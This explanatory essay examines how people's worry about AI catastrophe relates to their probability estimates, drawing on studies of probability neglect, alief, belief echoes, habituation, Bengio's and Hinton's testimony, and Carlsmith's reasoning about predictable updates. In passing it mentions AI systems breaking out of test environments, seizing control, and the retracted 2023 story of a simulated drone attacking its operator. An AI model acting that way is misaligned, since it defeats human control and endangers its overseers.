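In one study, researchers asked people for the highest price they would pay for investments with various chances of gains and losses. According to Sunstein, participants took the probabilities into account when deciding what to pay, but the probabilities had little effect on how worried they said they were. If people think about AI in the same way, someone who raised her estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 20% might give far more money to AI safety research but feel about as worried as before.

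### Plain cancer and gruesome cancer

In an experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, depending on the group. Half the groups read a plain description, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and that it ate away at the internal organs. Students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more".

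| Cancer risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter less to students who read the vivid description. Their average payment was 81% higher for the larger risk, compared with 173% higher among students who read the plain description. This fits his prediction, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

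The evidence for probability neglect is even weaker when the results are compared in dollars. The larger risk raised the average payment by almost the same amount with either description, about $123 with the plain one and about $108 with the vivid one. The percentage increases differ mainly because the vivid description raised the average payment for the smaller risk. Sunstein acknowledges that the vivid description may also have made students think the cancer was worse, which would be a reason to pay more to avoid it.

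The experiment shows that people respond less than proportionally to probability. Across both descriptions, the average payment roughly doubled when the risk rose tenfold, a statistically significant increase.

Sunstein found stronger support for an effect of emotion in studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues. The studies compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, a radioactive gas that doesn't. When outrage was high, people reacted the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in a million. Outrage raised their sense of threat and their intention to act about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk did. But a person who thinks a company has no right to expose her to radiation has a reason to act that doesn't depend on the exact odds, so her reaction needn't mean that fear made her ignore them.

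### A failed replication

In the best-known example of emotion weakening people's attention to probability, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of receiving their chosen prize, 70% did. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that a kiss is still exciting when it is unlikely, whereas a 1% chance of $50 is not.

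*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. This time, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small but statistically significant difference in the opposite direction from the original result. An unusual group of participants probably doesn't explain this, because the project involved laboratories in many countries and, according to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, the findings that failed to replicate failed in almost all the samples.

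Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, so its finding of $7 and $10 payments may be replicable. Their failure to replicate the other result still makes that finding less convincing, because Rottenstreich and Hsee explained both results in the same way.

For *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, including fever, insomnia and memory loss. Each student then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced the side effects with the amounts of money the student had named.

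Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She must choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. If she multiplies each amount by its probability, she gets 3 francs for fever (0.15 × 20) and 2.50 for insomnia (0.10 × 25), so she would choose the drug that might cause insomnia. If she ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse side effect, she would choose the drug that might cause fever.

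In pairs where the options had different expected losses, students chose the option with the smaller one 61% of the time when the losses were money and 49% of the time when they were side effects. On average, they reversed their choice in 46% of the pairs when money replaced side effects. Pachur and colleagues concluded that many students weighed outcomes by their probabilities when choosing between gambles, but compared only the outcomes when choosing between drugs.

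Some of this gap could arise without any neglect of probability. The amounts of money described the gambles exactly, but only roughly measured how much each student disliked the side effects. A student who hurriedly typed 20 francs for fever, but minded it much more, would appear to choose badly between drugs even if she weighed the odds perfectly. The final study avoids this problem by recording what information people looked up before choosing. Pachur and colleagues found that people paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

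An experiment with real electric shocks had a different result. In *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007), 37 people chose between pairs of possible shocks to the foot, such as a 1 in 6 chance of a strong shock or a 1 in 3 chance of a weaker one. They took the probabilities into account, and distorted them about as much as people in earlier studies did when considering hypothetical losses of money.

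These participants had first completed 120 trials in which they might receive a shock, so they were familiar with both the pain and the odds. They also saw two probabilities side by side, and none was lower than 1 in 6. Fear could still lead someone to ignore the difference between 1% and 20% if they saw only one of those figures and had no experience of the danger. But the experiment makes it unlikely that people stop using probabilities whenever an outcome frightens them.

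There is much better evidence that people respond too weakly to differences in small probabilities than that strong emotion is the reason. Pachur and colleagues' work gives the emotional explanation some support, but the failed replication and the experiment with real shocks count against any strong version of it.

### Weighting, availability and scope

Several other psychological tendencies can look like probability neglect. One is probability weighting, which is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Berns and colleagues used this formula for the weight that a person gives to a probability *p*:

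*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

People don't distort probabilities when γ (gamma) is 1, but they distort them more the further it falls below 1. The median γ in the experiment with real shocks was 0.685, close to Tversky and Kahneman's earlier figure of 0.69 for losses of money. With γ at 0.69, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, a 20% chance as 26%, and a 99% chance as 94.5%.

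Ordinary weighting of this kind can explain what Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants would pay to avoid the $20 penalty. If people value money in proportion to its amount, it predicts about $0.80 at a probability of 1% and $18.90 at 99%, close to the actual medians of $1 and $18. It can't explain what they would pay to avoid the shock. They would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock, so they should have paid about $0.40 to avoid a 1% chance, but they would pay $7.

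*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* treats probability neglect as an extreme form of probability weighting, with people distorting probabilities more when outcomes arouse strong feelings. The degree of distortion matters for AI risk. With ordinary weighting, an increase in someone's p(doom) from 1% to 20% would count as roughly a sixfold increase, which should be noticeable. With extreme neglect, she would hardly react to the same change.

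The effects of the availability heuristic may also be mistaken for probability neglect. People who use this heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose a man hears about an AI system breaking out of a test environment and raises his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10%. If he becomes more worried as a result, his worry still depends on his estimate, even if he raised it for a bad reason. If his estimate stays at 2% and he becomes just as worried, that looks more like probability neglect.

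Researchers often can't tell whether people ignored the probability or overestimated it, because they measured only behaviour. Sunstein gives the example of people who would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, although the second policy also covers terrorism. He thinks the word "terrorism" brings vivid images to mind and crowds out thoughts of probability. But the images could equally have made a deadly flight seem more probable. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask for probability estimates too.

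Scope insensitivity concerns the size of a harm, not its probability. A person shows it if she would pay the same to prevent an AI-designed disease that kills 10 million people as to prevent an equally likely one that kills a billion. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argue that people are insensitive to scope when they value things by feeling, and more sensitive when they calculate. Someone who imagines a hospital full of dying patients may picture much the same scene for either death toll.

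Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people in Britain and the United States to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that killed most of humanity but allowed the survivors to recover. People thought that extinction should be prevented but mostly didn't think it would be uniquely bad. More people judged it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

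Judging the step from normal life to near-extinction to be larger than the step from near-extinction to extinction isn't clearly scope insensitivity. A catastrophe that killed 80% of 8 billion people would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction would add only 1.6 billion. The judgment is therefore correct if only the deaths of people alive at the time count. It overlooks something only if the lives that future generations would have had should also count. In surveys about AI, people may react similarly to "a catastrophe that kills billions" and "human extinction" even if they have understood both phrases and thought about the numbers.

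### Dividing a budget among extinction risks

Probabilities also have to be calculated differently when extinction is at stake, and people find this difficult. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on reducing three independent existential risks. Their task was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened.

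Humanity has to survive every risk, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. With a 20% chance of surviving risk A and a 60% chance of surviving risk B, the overall chance is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%. Suppose that spending the whole budget on A would raise the chance of surviving A by 20 percentage points, and spending it all on B would raise the chance of surviving B by 30 points. Smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects.

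Risk B looks like the better buy, because the same money removes more risk. But the results are as follows.

| Spending on A | Spending on B | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| $100 million | $0 | 40% | 60% | 24% |

Spending everything on A is best. Going from 20% to 40% doubles the chance of surviving A, which doubles the overall chance of survival. Going from 60% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.5. An extra percentage point is worth more when the chance of survival is low because it is a larger proportional increase.

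Elga and colleagues derive a general rule from this. They define a risk's "complacency" as the current chance of surviving it divided by the improvement that the whole budget would buy. Complacency is 1 for risk A (20 ÷ 20) and 2 for risk B (60 ÷ 30). Money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency. That risk's complacency rises as the chance of surviving it improves, and once it equals that of the next risk, further money should be split equally between the two. In this example, A's complacency reaches 2 just as the budget runs out. A larger budget would leave some money for B.

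In the first experiment, 783 Americans each worked on six problems in which they divided money among three risks. Their two main errors were spreading the money too evenly and spending too little on the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. They did better at spending more on risks that money could reduce more easily.

To measure these errors, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula that gave separate weights to the current chance of surviving a risk and to how much the money would help. The best allocations implied weights of 3.63 for the chance of survival and 2.98 for the effect of money, while participants' choices implied 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore gave the effect of money about four-fifths of the weight they should have, and the current chance of survival only about a quarter.

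Clearer instructions did not improve the allocations. The original instructions described how far each project would reduce the chance of disaster, which may have confused participants, so Elga and colleagues tried again with nearly 1,300 new people and described everything as a chance of survival. They also told some of them the number by which each project would multiply that chance, which left them less to calculate, but this didn't improve the allocations either. The multipliers may have made the task harder to understand, because 59% of the people who received them failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

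Participants gave too little weight to a probability, which resembles probability neglect. Fear is unlikely to be the cause, because the disasters had no names or descriptions and the money was imaginary. People probably found it hard to think about mathematical products and fell back on comparing how much each project achieves per dollar, a habit that works well for most purchases.

The size of this mistake depends on how high the risks are. The experiment included many risks that humanity would probably not survive, whereas most people who worry about AI think humanity probably will survive. If the chance of surviving AI is 80% and the chance of surviving engineered pandemics is 99%, raising the AI figure by one percentage point increases the overall chance of survival by 1.25% in relative terms, while raising the pandemic figure by one point increases it by 1.01%. Overlooking this difference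 would matter little. The mistake is much larger for people who are very pessimistic. For someone whose p(doom) is 99%, a project that cut it to 98% would double humanity's chance of surviving AI.

### Equally worried at 1% and 20%

Suppose Priya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and Tom puts it at 20%. Both tell a pollster they worry about it "a fair amount". They gave the same answer despite a twentyfold difference in their estimates, which looks like probability neglect.

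It may not be, because they may have different catastrophes in mind. If Tom is thinking of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10 million people and Priya is thinking of extinction, her expected loss is 40 times his, and by that measure she should be more worried. The pollster would also need to know how soon each expects the catastrophe and how much each can do about it.

Or one of them may simply be more prone to worry, which questions about burglary, flu and missing trains would help to reveal.

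They may also have put different amounts of thought into their probability estimates. Tom may have said 20% because he had to give some number. Sunstein criticizes probability neglect but makes an exception for situations in which people can't assign probabilities at all, where he thinks they might do well to focus on the worst case. Someone who considers her own estimate little better than a guess has less reason to base her level of worry on it.

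Even if all these explanations fail, equal worry doesn't show which of them is neglecting probability. Priya could be treating a small chance almost as a certainty, or Tom could be treating a substantial one as negligible. Following them over time would help. If Priya's estimate rose to 20% and Tom's fell to 1%, but nothing else changed and their worry stayed the same, that would be good evidence of neglect.

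## Why feelings can lag behind changed beliefs

Someone whose probability estimate rises while her worry stays the same may be neglecting probability. Alternatively, whatever changed her estimate may not be the kind of thing that changes feelings, or her feelings may take longer to change. A lag would end, perhaps when something made the danger easier to imagine, whereas neglect would last as long as she thought about the risk in the same way.

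### What moves a feeling and what moves an estimate

Loewenstein and colleagues explain these mismatches with their risk-as-feelings hypothesis. They propose that people judge how likely and how bad a risk is and, at the same time, feel something about it, such as fear or dread. The judgement and the feeling influence each other, and both influence behaviour, but when they conflict, behaviour often follows the feeling.

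The hypothesis concerns what a person feels now when she thinks about the risk, rather than what she expects to feel later, such as regret at not having bought insurance. Older theories of choice could count expected feelings among the consequences of a decision. But expected feelings can differ from current ones. A person can confidently predict that an AI catastrophe would devastate her and feel little while doing so.

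According to Loewenstein and colleagues, explicit estimates depend mostly on evidence about probabilities and outcomes. Feelings depend on several other things too, including vividness. For example, "Jack sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident" arouses less feeling than a sentence in which a lorry rolls onto Jack's car and crushes his skull. Jack dies in both, and neither sentence contains information about how common such accidents are.

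People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know somebody who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. Howard Kunreuther and his co-workers found that experience still made a difference after they had allowed for how likely people thought a disaster was, so learning that floods are more common than they thought doesn't fully explain why these people buy more insurance.

The third influence is nearness in time. Breznitz (1971) told people that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The 12-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two. Monat (1976) used waits of 1, 3 and 12 minutes and found that people with longer waits also reported less anxiety. The shock was equally certain in every group, so differences in estimated probability are unlikely to explain these results.

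*Risk as Feelings* describes two experiments by Ned Welch on whether people also behave differently as a danger gets closer. In the first, he offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. In the second, half the students first watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*. Of these, 6% agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of the others.

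Nine volunteers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and fear may not be the whole explanation. People tend to lower their expectations shortly before they find out how they did, so some of the students may have come to think that their joke would not get a laugh. Their estimates would then have changed along with their feelings.

If feelings and probability estimates have different causes, one should sometimes change without the other. The earlier function *W*(*p*, *S*, *c*, *t*) expressed worry in terms of probability, severity, control and time, but it should also include vividness (*v*) and personal experience (*e*). A technical argument about AI raises *p* but not *v* or *e*. If *W* rises only slowly with *p*, as the laboratory work on insensitivity to odds suggests, worry will hardly change. A realistic film about an AI takeover raises *v*, and therefore worry, even if *p* stays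 the same. Worry should also rise as an expected date gets closer, even without any news.

An experiment by Bechara and colleagues (1997) shows how far feelings can diverge from beliefs. Players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but occasionally imposed losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly just before they drew from a risky deck. Players with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not. They returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, even though they reportedly understood the game thoroughly and wanted to win. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these players knew the decks were risky but could not feel afraid of them, though they accept that the brain damage may also have impaired other abilities.

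Saying that feelings lag behind beliefs is more specific than saying that the two don't match, because a lag implies that the feelings eventually catch up. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this may happen with dangers that evolution has not prepared people to fear. People readily become afraid of snakes and heights, but they react with little fear to cars and cigarettes even when they know the dangers. An animal might likewise be slow to fear an unfamiliar poisonous flower. This is an analogy, not a finding, and it isn't clear that it applies to AI, because although superhuman computer programs would be new, our ancestors did face stronger enemies and large predators.

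Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI, has tried to use these older fears. According to TechSpot, he told an interviewer in 2025 that the best way to understand the danger "emotionally" was to imagine owning a very cute tiger cub without being sure that it wouldn't want to kill you when it grew up. If the comparison makes listeners more worried, it does so mainly by giving them something to picture, since it provides no evidence about how likely an AI takeover is.

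### The glass walkway

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response that can persist even when it conflicts with a person's beliefs. Her first example in *Alief and Belief* (2008) is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter watched one visitor grip the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent centre. Gendler argues that people who walk on it must believe the glass will hold, since they wouldn't step onto it otherwise. Yet they also have an alief, which she puts into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

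Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state with three associated parts. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets them off together. On the walkway, the parts are the appearance of a long drop, a feeling of fear and a readiness to step back. The visitor can have this response without believing that she is in danger.

Gendler rejects several more familiar explanations for the visitor's hesitation. The visitor isn't trying to fool anybody or deceiving herself, because she will readily say that the walkway is safe and would bet on it. She hasn't forgotten that it is safe, or she would do something more dramatic than hesitate. She also isn't gambling, the way someone does when they leave their umbrella at home and hope it won't rain.

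Experiments by Paul Rozin and his colleagues fit this account. People watched sugar go into two bottles and chose which to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were then reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labelled "sodium cyanide". In a later version, the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant. The headline "AI will not wipe out humanity" might unsettle some readers in the same way, even if they believed it.

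Most of Gendler's examples involve alarm that a person's beliefs don't support. The idea applies equally well to the reverse case, in which someone believes that AI is dangerous but feels calm. A visitor to the Skywalk sees a drop and feels afraid, even though she knows the glass will hold her. An office worker who has just raised her p(doom) to 20% sees the same text box that helped her with spreadsheets before, and it sets off the same associations of something familiar and useful.

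Some philosophers doubt that alief is a distinct kind of mental state, since it might be just a thought, a feeling and an impulse that happen to occur together. Gendler replies that a state can need three terms to describe it without having three separate components, and that alief may be the more basic state out of which belief and desire develop. Her reply shows only that alief could be a single state. She also allows that some aliefs may lack any obvious feeling or readiness to act, so it is harder to see what unites the parts. Albahari (2014) holds that alief is real but explains less than Gendler claims.

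*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) offers an account that doesn't rely on alief. In this account, believing something partly means being disposed to act and react as though it were true. Someone who sincerely judges one thing but regularly reacts as if the opposite were true is therefore in an "in-between" state, and it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

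This disagreement affects how to interpret a probability estimate. If Gendler is right, the office worker fully believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and her calm doesn't change that. If Schwitzgebel is right, "20%" is what she judges when asked, and a person who never feels or acts as if there were such a chance only partly believes it. Her belief would then have only half changed, so her feelings would not be lagging behind it.

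### Feelings that outlive their reasons

Feelings can also lag in the other direction, when a person stops believing something but still feels as she did before. In *Affective Perseverance*, Sherman and Kim (2002) tested this by teaching participants English meanings for Chinese characters, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and then telling them the meanings were wrong. The participants' feelings about the characters persisted, and two further studies ruled out alternative explanations.

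Chinese characters suit this purpose because people who can't read them have few other reasons to like one more than another, so once the meaning is removed, little remains to justify the feeling. The drawback is that mild liking for a written character is very different from fear of a catastrophe.

In the fourth study in *Affective perseverance*, people's feelings did change when the correction itself carried the opposite feeling, whereas the neutral corrections in the first three studies had left them in place. To cancel the effect of a frightening story, people may need to hear a story that is reassuring in its own right, not just that the frightening one is false.

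In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its own operator. The Air Force later denied the story, as the New Statesman noted the following month. A reader who accepted the denial would have had no reason left to be alarmed by that drone. But Sherman and Kim's results suggest that some of her unease would have remained, because "it didn't happen" is a neutral correction.

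The political scientist Emily Thorson found a similar effect for attitudes to politicians. In the three experiments in *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016), negative political information continued to affect people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. *Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes these as effects of false information that can survive a successful correction.

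Thorson's results suggest that belief echoes can arise either automatically or through deliberation, so not every echo is a lagging feeling. A voter might accept that an accusation was false but reason that honest politicians don't attract many accusations. Her attitude would then follow from a new belief, perhaps a poor one. Somebody who heard that the drone story was false might similarly conclude that the military must be building something like it. To identify a lag, researchers would have to show that this person's estimate had returned to its earlier level while their worry had not.

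Feelings don't always outlast the beliefs behind them. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler discredited positive claims about politicians and found a "punishment effect", in which people turned against the politician instead of keeping some of their goodwill. An AI company whose reassuring safety claim turned out to be false could therefore end up worse off than if it had never made the claim.

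### Estimates that never moved

A person can also stay calm after hearing alarming evidence because she has not changed her mind. If her estimate stays at 2% and her worry doesn't change either, the two still match. Any mistake is in how she responded to the evidence.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, argued that people commonly give bad news less weight than good news when they revise their beliefs. They asked volunteers to estimate their own chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each estimate, they showed the volunteer how often the misfortune happens to people in similar circumstances, and later asked for a second estimate. Volunteers changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

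Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, objected that the method can make unbiased people look optimistic. One problem is that it can misclassify good news as bad. For example, a non-smoker might think the average person has a 30% chance of some disease and that her own chance is 10%. She then learns that the average is really 20%. This is good news, and if her reasons for thinking herself safer than average still hold, she should lower her estimate to about 6%. But the method classifies it as bad news because 20% is higher than her own 10%, so it counts her lower estimate as a change in the wrong direction.

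Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that ideal reasoners could appear biased for these reasons. They then ran five experiments, compared the answers with what Bayes' rule required, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied with further tests and still found the bias. Burton and colleagues (2022) have since found apparently lopsided updating even for neutral life events, where no answer counts as good or bad news. A fault in the method explains this more easily than optimism does.

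These experiments are therefore weak evidence that people ignore bad news about AI. They also differ from the AI case because nobody can look up how often civilisations survive the invention of superhuman AI. A person who hears that an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% has learned an opinion, and she may have good reasons not to move her own estimate far towards it.

### Getting used to it

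Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Someone might lose a night's sleep after her first conversation about human extinction and be barely bothered by her fortieth, even though she would give the same probability after both. A pollster who recorded only her worry could easily conclude that something had reassured her.

With nuclear weapons, as with COVID-19 in England, it is hard to tell whether people grew used to the danger or learned that it was smaller than it had seemed. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the interviewer asked Hinton whether people had thought their days were numbered when nuclear weapons were new. "Yes, I was there," he said. "We did." Those who later felt less frightened may have grown used to the weapons, but every decade without a nuclear war was also some evidence that war was less likely than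 they had feared.

There is less evidence of this kind about AI. If the danger comes from systems more capable than any that exist, a year without a catastrophe before anyone builds them is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. People may still become less worried during that year.

Faded fear can also return. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which animals learned to fear a tone that came before an electric shock. When the tone sounded repeatedly without a shock, the animals stopped reacting to it. But the fear could return on its own over time, or after another shock. If worry about AI behaves similarly, people who have stopped reacting to repeated warnings could become alarmed again after a single incident, and more alarmed than the resulting increase in the probability of a catastrophe would justify.

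### Bengio and Hinton

Two of the best-known AI researchers have described a gap between what they think about catastrophic risk and what they feel, similar to the gap the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described between his head and his gut. One is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI. He writes that he could follow the arguments intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself or his career.

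The rest of the essay makes this a less clear case of a feeling lagging behind a belief. Bengio says the book did not change his view that AI research was, on balance, going well. He also thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. If so, his calm in 2019 matched his beliefs at the time, because the argument, though he could follow it, had barely changed his expectations and gave him little reason to be afraid.

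Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, his expectations had changed, and he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He writes that his concern grew gradually during that same winter and spring. TIME describes a "visceral" first reaction to ChatGPT, then months of adjusting both intellectually and emotionally. His beliefs and feelings seem to have changed at roughly the same time, or at least nothing in his account shows that one changed well before the other.

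Bengio identifies something that could slow changes in both beliefs and feelings. Researchers want to think of themselves as doing good, he writes, and it is painful to consider that they may have contributed to something destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. Someone who brushes it aside may keep a high estimate of the risk and avoid feeling anything about it, while someone who looks for reassurance may never raise the estimate at all. Bengio says that on some days he wishes he could brush the whole subject away. He also says he often thinks of his 20-month-old grandchild, and a particular child is much easier to picture than the human species.

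Hinton's statements are closer to a real separation between belief and feeling. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google so he could speak freely, he told an audience in Cambridge, "I still can't take this seriously, emotionally." A few days later, he told the New Statesman, "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying," and added, "I just believe it intellectually." When the interviewer asked what was stopping him, he said it was too awful.

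The same interview suggests that nearness in time mattered to Hinton. In 2015 he thought AI would not match the human brain until at least 2070. When the interviewer asked why that hadn't been alarming enough, he said that things that will happen in his children's lifetime matter much more to him than things that won't, and that people in general are like this.

Two years later, Hinton told the podcast interviewer, "I haven't come to terms with it emotionally yet." This may not mean the same thing as his remarks in 2023, because someone who can't take a threat seriously feels too little about it, while someone who hasn't come to terms with it may feel a great deal and find it hard to bear. Hinton went on to say that he doesn't like to think about what could happen to his children and younger relatives. Nobody asked him to rate his fear, so we can't tell whether he became more frightened between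 the two interviews or had been avoiding the same fear all along.

Hinton's "intellectual" belief is also less of a calculation than the word suggests. He often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, but he told the podcast interviewer this was "just gut", and Fortune quotes him calling the same range for an AI takeover a "wild guess". He is probably contrasting accepting an argument with being moved by it, rather than a precise probability with a feeling.

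Testimony like this shows that an expert can sincerely give a substantial probability of catastrophe and say that his emotions don't match it, but not how common this is. Bengio and Hinton helped create the technology they are warning about, which gives them reasons for avoidance that most people lack. Bengio was also describing his state of mind four years later, when he knew what had happened since.

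When people say they don't feel the threat of AI, we can't infer which side of the debate they are on. David Barber, who directs an AI centre at University College London, told the New Statesman that he had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but didn't "get a visceral sense of them". Hinton, who is on the other side of the debate, could have said the same. But Barber also doubts that anyone will give these systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats, so his lack of feeling is consistent with his beliefs.

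Journalists' accounts of other people's emotions need particular care. The BBC reported in a May 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and the New Statesman repeated the claim three weeks later, but Bengio says he never said this.

Hinton's estimate of the danger from AI seems to have been enough to change his behaviour, even though he said he couldn't take the danger seriously emotionally. He left Google and has spent much of his time since warning people about it. By contrast, he told the podcast interviewer that he is scared of cyberattacks, a smaller and nearer danger, and has spread his family's savings across three Canadian banks in case one of them fails.

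## When a predictable rise in alarm is inconsistent

If feelings respond mainly to what is vivid and close, people can sometimes predict their own alarm. In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith asked whether this reveals a mistake in their probability estimates. He had noticed that when a company releases an AI system that is clearly better than the last one, many people who weren't worried about an AI catastrophe become much more worried. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But some of them would have said a year earlier that such a system was very likely, so they learned little from its release.

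Carlsmith thinks he has made this mistake himself. He had long expected language models to improve fast, yet he still felt a jolt when he first used the latest ones. In April 2023, he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated world and organised a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined to believe he was living in a simulation, although a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

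He recommends working out in advance how alarmed you would be by the AI systems you expect, and taking that into account now. His argument depends on a rule about how probability estimates can change.

### The average of future estimates

Suppose a woman is about to learn whether some event *E* has happened, and *H* is the hypothesis that AI causes a catastrophe. Her estimate today should satisfy

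P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)

Here P(*H* | *E*) is the estimate she should hold if *E* has happened, and P(*H* | not *E*) is the one she should hold if it hasn't. Today's estimate is therefore the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with Spee, a confessor to accused witches, who saw that accusers treated whatever a woman did as proof of guilt. If she fled, she was guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. If either action would have made the accusers more certain, they should have been more certain before she acted. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone worried about AI make a similar mistake by saying that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical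 arguments for comfort.

Carlsmith points out that people can consistently predict the direction in which their estimate will probably move, though they sometimes conclude that they never should. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her estimate is about to rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, explains that the rule requiring this balance covers "both the direction of the update and its magnitude".

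The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let *p* be the woman's estimate today and *q* the chance that it ever reaches *x* times *p*. If it never gets that high, the lowest it can go is zero. The average of her future estimates is then at least *q* × *xp*, and it has to equal *p*:

*q* × *xp* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ 1/*x*

This holds for a rise at any time, because she can apply the averaging rule to the moment when her estimate first gets that high. If she now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, she should think her estimate has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

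These limits are strictest for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad's earlier estimate of 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound, and Carlsmith suspects this is the larger disagreement.

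People who are waiting for some sign of respectability can also break this rule. Suppose a man says he will keep his estimate below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for AI risk. If he thinks this has a 10% chance of happening and would raise his estimate above 1%, his estimate should already be above 0.1%.

Large falls can be much more likely than large rises. As a commenter on the essay noticed, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could have a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. Her estimate would probably halve, but the average, weighted by those chances, is still 10%. For people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, the limit applies to their estimate of survival instead. Someone who puts catastrophe at 99.99% should think it at most 1% likely that her estimate will ever drop to 99%, because her estimate of survival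 would have to rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

### Selling doom too cheaply

Carlsmith's main example concerns a model he called GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose Leila thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of doom at 50% if she saw that it was, and at 10% if she saw that it wasn't.

Before seeing the model, though, she can't feel how alarming it would be. She guesses she would put the probability of doom at only 20% after seeing it.

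| | Chance | Leila's forecast of her estimate | The estimate she would really hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is scary smart | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model is not scary smart | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 18% | 42% |

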